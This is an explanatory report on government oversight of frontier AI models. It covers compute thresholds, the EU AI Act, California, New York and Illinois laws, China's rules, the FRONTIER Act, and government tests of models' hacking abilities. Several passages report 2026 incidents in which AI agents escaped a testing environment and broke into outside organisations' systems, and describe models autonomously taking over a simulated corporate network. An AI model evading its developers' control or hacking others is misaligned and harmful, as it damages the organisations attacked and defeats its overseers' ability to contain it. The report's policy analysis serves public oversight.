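# Government Oversight of the Most Powerful AI Models: The Case for It and the Main Objections

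## What is a frontier AI model, and what would overseeing it involve?

Government oversight of frontier AI means that public authorities, or outsiders working to public rules, examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model handles many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract or fixing a program, whereas older AI systems did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of building a frontier model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. People disagree about how closely governments should examine these models, whether they should do so before the public gets access, and whether they should be able to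 refuse a release.

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a set of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Developers set them through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, they feed the network an enormous body of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction to make the next one slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct. Finally, they build the model into a product with filters, web access and other tools, as OpenAI did when it built GPT-5 into ChatGPT.

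Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so nobody can simply read off from them what the model can do. Developers find out by testing, and sometimes discover abilities they did not predict. This is the basic reason people propose examining finished models.

A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse, block accounts, and change the model or take it offline. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Other people can then run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor what they do nor recall the copies. Developers also use models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and outsiders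 know very little about this internal use.

Governments worry about both misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or working out how to make a pathogen. Loss of control means a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and treats everyday failures such as invented legal citations separately. According to the report, for a severe case to occur, a model must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be in a setting that gives it the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are.

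The distinction changes what an overseer has to check. For misuse, the overseer checks what the model lets a person do beyond what existing tools allow (the marginal risk) and how well the safeguards hold. For loss of control, the model's own tendencies matter too, and a check at public release may come too late because the company has already been running the model internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers both. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Like the marginal risk test, it excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

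### Which models count

"At or near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so legislators look for something they can measure. Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training has even finished, and needs no test of the model to do so. For many dense language models, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

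$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 is bookkeeping. Each weight costs roughly two operations per token on the way forward through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and roughly four on the way back, when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

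$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

That is about 20 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 20,000 chips, at the chip speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes in one of its examples.

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of July 2026, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. This puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk", which carries the heaviest duties. California defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. The example model's training took more than three times the EU's threshold but only a little over a third of California's, so it falls in the EU's systemic-risk class but is not a frontier model under California's definition.

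Both numbers are less precise than they look. The formula covers one training run, while both jurisdictions also count later training. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so the example model would cross the threshold if its developer used about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ more operations on reinforcement learning. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, and it accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. But it doesn't count the compute used to train the "parent" in distillation, a method in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability while its own official figure stays low.

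Computation at the time of use is a bigger gap. A developer can improve a finished model's results without more training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from these methods and from post-training, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger training runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU and British approaches and a since-revoked US order, and found that none of them attaches any duty to compute at the time of use. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ training operations when the model answers in one pass, but might need only $10^{24}$, a tenth of the EU's threshold, when the model uses heavy computation after training.

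Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified the threshold it chose. As evidence, she cited small models that beat larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She proposed adjusting the threshold each year based on the models released, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Her examples mostly compare newer models with older ones, so they are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence that compute is useless to a regulator in a given year.

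Even the defenders of compute make modest claims for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it one tool among many, to be supplemented by capability tests, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". Ansari would also keep it as a first screen. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a revised measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. But users decide much of the latter after release, so the revised measure loses the main advantage of training compute, which is that a developer can know it in advance. Compute seems good enough for deciding which models to examine, but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

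Company revenue is even easier to establish. California uses it in addition to compute, imposing the heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small firms, but revenue measures a company's ability to handle the paperwork rather than the risk its models pose. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up with billions in investment but few sales avoids the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

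Defining frontier models by tested ability comes closest to what people are worried about. The EU allows for this alongside compute, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, and US Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold of hacking ability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the frontier as the general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that this misses some models, such as one trained on specialised data that might be dangerous in biology but mediocre at everything else. Somebody also has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules on testing apply to it. And any threshold based on ability is only as good as the tests, which do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use.

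### Forms of oversight, from lightest to strictest

People who say they favour or oppose "regulating frontier AI" can mean any of the following. The list is ordered roughly by how much control the government has over the decision to release a model.

1. Published safety frameworks. The developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. An authority learns the company's plan and, where the law makes the plan binding, can penalise the company for breaking it. It does not get to choose the plan. As the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the state's bill, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and the bill prescribes no particular standard.

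2. Incident reports. The developer tells the authority when something has gone wrong, in California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The authority learns about real failures and can warn others, but only afterwards. Much depends on the definition. In California the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a good many near misses stay private.

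3. Independent audit. Outside experts check the company's claims against non-public evidence, such as internal records and staff interviews, and they look at the whole organisation as well as the model. An authority learns whether the published account is true. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors also need something to audit against, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most AI-specific risk standards date from before general-purpose models.

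4. Voluntary testing. The developer lets outsiders examine a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, often before release. The outsiders may be private evaluators or an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The authority sees the model itself, on terms that the developer has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues point out the weakness: testers who want access to the next model have a reason to go easy on this one.

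5. Mandatory testing. The developer must submit the model for examination, or run prescribed tests and hand over the results, before release. The authority no longer depends on goodwill and can compare all the developers in scope. It has no power, from this rule alone, to stop a release.

6. Prior approval, or licensing. The developer may not release the model until an authority permits it. Some proposals start earlier. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems in the first place, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part.

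7. Power to withdraw a model. The authority can act after release, on evidence from actual use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models in the systemic-risk class, request that a provider recall one from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall works on a closed model. With an open-weight model it can end official distribution, but the downloaded copies remain.

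Mandatory testing and prior approval are different rules, though much of the public argument treats them as one. Suppose a test indicates that a model helps novices make a pathogen. Under mandatory testing alone, the authority learns the result, but the developer may still release the model. To stop the release, officials need a separate power and a reason to use it. Under prior approval, the developer cannot release the model until the authority approves it, so if officials do nothing, the model stays unreleased.

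Objections to prior approval often don't apply to mandatory testing, and vice versa. The risk that officials might hold back a model they dislike simply by doing nothing is a serious objection to prior approval, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to hand over test results. Unreliable tests can misinform the authority under either policy, but under prior approval they can also lead it to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Mandatory testing, too, can cause delay if the tests are slow and the developer has to wait for them. Some designs fall between the two, such as a fixed testing period after which the developer may go ahead unless the authority has formally objected, with reasons that a court can review.

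## What have governments and international bodies done so far?

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers and AI executives to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Some of the pressure for oversight had come from the industry. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models.

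The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. The summit's lasting results were an expert report on the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the first government bodies set up to test models. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute that week, and the US announced one inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Neither institute could compel developers to provide their models, so both relied on agreements for access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

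President Biden had gone a little further two days before the summit. His Executive Order 14110 required any company training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the weights and what its own safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order didn't require officials to examine the models, and it gave nobody the power to block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it.

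At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, this last promise is stricter than anything in the American laws that came later. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it, and it faced no penalty for being wrong or late. Several signatories had published nothing by the deadline. Still, legislators built on the commitments, and the American state laws mostly require the safety frameworks that the companies promised in Seoul.

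In October 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, published a code of conduct that asks developers to test their models internally and externally before release. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither the G7 nor the UN can impose requirements on developers.

### The turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, the next summit in the series was held in Paris, where the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI there. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The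 US and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text contained too little on national security.

Both countries then renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June and was made industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. The new names mattered less than they seemed to at the time, because both bodies went on testing models for hacking and biological abilities, the tests most directly relevant to catastrophic misuse. The Congressional Research Service describes the American change as an apparent shift from AI safety (giving systems human values) to AI security (protection from threats such as cyberattacks).

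In 2026, the hacking ability of new models shifted opinion toward oversight. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks but does not require developers to let the government examine such models before release.

### The rules compared

While the federal government was changing its policy, other authorities were legislating. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and China had regulated generative AI since 2023. California, New York and Illinois passed laws where Congress had not. The table sets out their rules for the most capable models as of December 2026.

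| Rule | Who is covered | Due before release | Incident reports and penalties | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models (applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Developers that put a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations on the EU market, or one that the Commission designates | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, and mitigation of risks; under the code of practice, a report on the model to the AI Office | Serious incidents without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days. Fines up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
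| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report on the model; from large developers, also a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework | 72 hours. Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
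| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework; from 2028, a yearly independent audit, whatever the release date | Critical safety incidents | No |
| China, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Services for the mainland public that could sway opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and a filing that the authorities accept | Illegal content, promptly; serious network incidents within hours under a general rule. Warnings, correction orders, suspension | Yes |

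### The European Union

A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold, or will cross it, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act gives very little detail on how to do this. Independent experts worked with the industry to draft a code of practice that supplies the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

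Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are obeying the Act. Those that refuse must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, the developer writes a safety framework, applies it to each model, and gives a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The chapter also comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring outside tests before release. The developer must have qualified independent evaluators of its choice examine the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. Because there are few such evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

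The code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, while California requires developers to report such a theft only after a death or an injury.

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, although *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers as including evaluation before release. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The unit responsible for evaluations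 had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to cover every frontier developer selling in Europe, which probably explains why enforcement has so far consisted mostly of asking for documents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection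 with particular incidents.

In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations over the summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first real test of the rules. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. Its duties fall on developers that put models on the European market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a testing environment. If the sceptics are right, the strictest law in the West has a gap at the testing stage, where a loss of control might first occur. The question was still open in late November, when civil society groups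 were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models was much stricter than its current law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test these models for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost whether or not they were being used for something risky. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and they recommended making companies disclose more and giving the state ways to check those disclosures. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that approach.

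Industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill alongside labour and AI safety groups, according to California State Assembly records from when the bill was before the Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

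California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It may not punish employees who report dangers. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue.

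However, the attorney general has to learn of a violation before suing. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough". SB 53 also did not cover the hack that OpenAI's agent carried out in the summer of 2026, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a company's computers usually causes neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

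In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors. The paper argues that SB 53 should be judged by what it lets governments learn. Because AI changes so fast, regulating early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use when writing later laws. The paper calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It also notes that during the law's first year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws.

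The paper's list of what California still has to do amounts to a fairly serious criticism. The state needs more people and better methods for evaluating models, has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first two are the "verify" half of the title. Basic choices also remain open, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The paper is meant to guide the people running the law, not to score each company's compliance. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Since people this close to the subject had every reason to present the law as a success, their admission that verification is weak carries some weight.

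California has begun to add AI auditors but so far does not require anyone to use them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws. SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors, and a developer that hires one may cite the audit in its defence if it is sued over harm from its AI. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November whether to add mandatory verification, auditors stationed inside companies and emergency shutdown. Moses also points out that any binding standard for release would meet federal resistance, since a Justice Department task force already targets the state's AI laws.

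The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act remains distinctive in that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration for large developers.

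Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, address ARI's complaint because someone outside the company will check whether it has kept its commitments. However, companies release models much more often than once a year, so a developer could release several between audits.

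All three states have built their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The paper calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is probably true, but the laws give little indication of what should come next.

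### China

China is the only jurisdiction in the table where a developer needs the state's agreement before launching. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service able to sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test the service themselves, and the company waits to launch until they accept the filing.

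A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of people's rights. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time and refuse at least 95% of the questions the developer has marked for refusal.

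These tests cover what a chatbot will say in public, and they are a poor guide to whether a model could break into a hospital's network or help someone build a weapon. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a company can build and run a very capable model without filing anything as long as it does not offer the model to the public. China has published voluntary guidance that discusses catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but its binding rules mainly concern content. China's experience shows that a state can run a prior approval system for a large and fast-moving AI industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether prior approval catches dangerous abilities.

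Some Chinese experts also want the second kind of test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, recommended evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommended setting thresholds in advance and having the option of shutting a system down. The report does not represent any government's position. It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance, so creating an agency seems to be easier than doing that work. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

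### The bills in Congress

A federal law could replace all three state laws, and several members of Congress have tried to write one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have had to hire "independent verification organizations", auditors licensed by the director of CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the auditors would have reported twice a year, and whenever the director asked, on whether a company was obeying the law and taking adequate precautions.

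Few people were satisfied with the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a commentary that the draft was the best federal framework introduced so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted a narrower override of state law and stronger federal powers.

The next version went some way towards both. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duty:

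- Every developer of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would publish a report on the model when deploying it, and would report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo an annual audit. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years.
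- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have a licensed verifier assessing it continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

The spending test largely closes the gap that California's revenue test leaves for well-funded start-ups with few sales. The definition of an incident is also broader than California's, because it includes any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI's summer hack would therefore have been much more likely to count.

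The verifier's main job would be to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

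The bill would let the government stop a model, but developers could still release one without prior approval. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have some practical effect, because in 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities even though no statute of this kind was in place. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

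In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that might go further. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in the federal courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

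None of this has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and that no further action had followed by early September. A week later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Every pending bill dies when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control after winning both chambers in November. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

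### How many of these rules require outside testing or approval?

Of the five sets of rules in the table, only China's makes a developer wait for an official decision before launching, and the tests used to make that decision are mostly about content. No American or European law requires approval before the release of a frontier model.

Outside testing is only slightly more common. Under the EU's code of practice, independent evaluators should examine a model before release, but developers can decline to sign the code, and it has exceptions even for those who sign. Illinois will require developers to have an outside audit once a year from 2028, which is different from testing each model before release. California and New York require no outside testing, and the British and American institutes still need the developer's consent to test a model.

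Western laws now in force mostly require developers to publish what they intend to do and report certain kinds of failure. Only the EU's law gives an authority express power to pull a frontier model from the market because of the risks it poses, and the European Commission has not yet used that power. Outside China, licensing exists only in proposals, although some critics object to the current laws as a licensing regime. Western laws also don't require governments to check the most powerful models before release, although some people say that governments now do so.

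## How dangerous are the most capable models?

Legislators wrote most of these rules with hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in mind, and the evidence for the three is very uneven. The evidence on hacking comes from government tests, independent reviews and a rise in real attacks since the autumn of 2026. For biological weapons, it comes from a few controlled trials with mixed results, and for loss of control, from a series of incidents in 2026 in which models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

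A model that scores high on a test of dangerous abilities will not necessarily cause harm. That also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. It also matters a good deal who ran the test. Developers have an interest in dramatic results, because a model that sounds too powerful to release also attracts buyers.

### Hacking in tests

The most striking result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for models to attack, without human help. To do this, a model must plan the attack, carry out many steps in a workable order and recover when one of them fails.

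Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it, with help from a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Here it left none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

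| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared passing a test with building one when they compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test network. A fair comparison would be with human attackers on the same network.

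Twelve successes in twelve runs is also a small sample. If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of twelve straight successes is $p^{12}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is less than about 0.78. The runs are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more than three times in four on this network, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

The test conditions matter more than the sample size. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do if those safeguards fail, not what a member of the public could do with it. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company.

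A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can spread through a network than of how well they can break in from outside, and the institute plans to test the two separately. The lack of internet access may have held the models back, as may the size of the network. It was smaller than most companies' networks, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

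The institute told readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings do seem to understate the models' ability, since longer runs or better prompting might have improved the results. They less clearly understate the danger, because an alert security team might have stopped the models early.

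The result agrees with OpenAI's own assessment, which rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants fuller access.

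In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private evaluator Irregular found a similar jump when it compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", even though Astra got through the British range in every completed run.

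The speed of the change is hard to dispute. In April 2026 the institute had reported the first model to complete an easier range, a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said officials had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

The model that completed the easier range was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk that needed urgent action.

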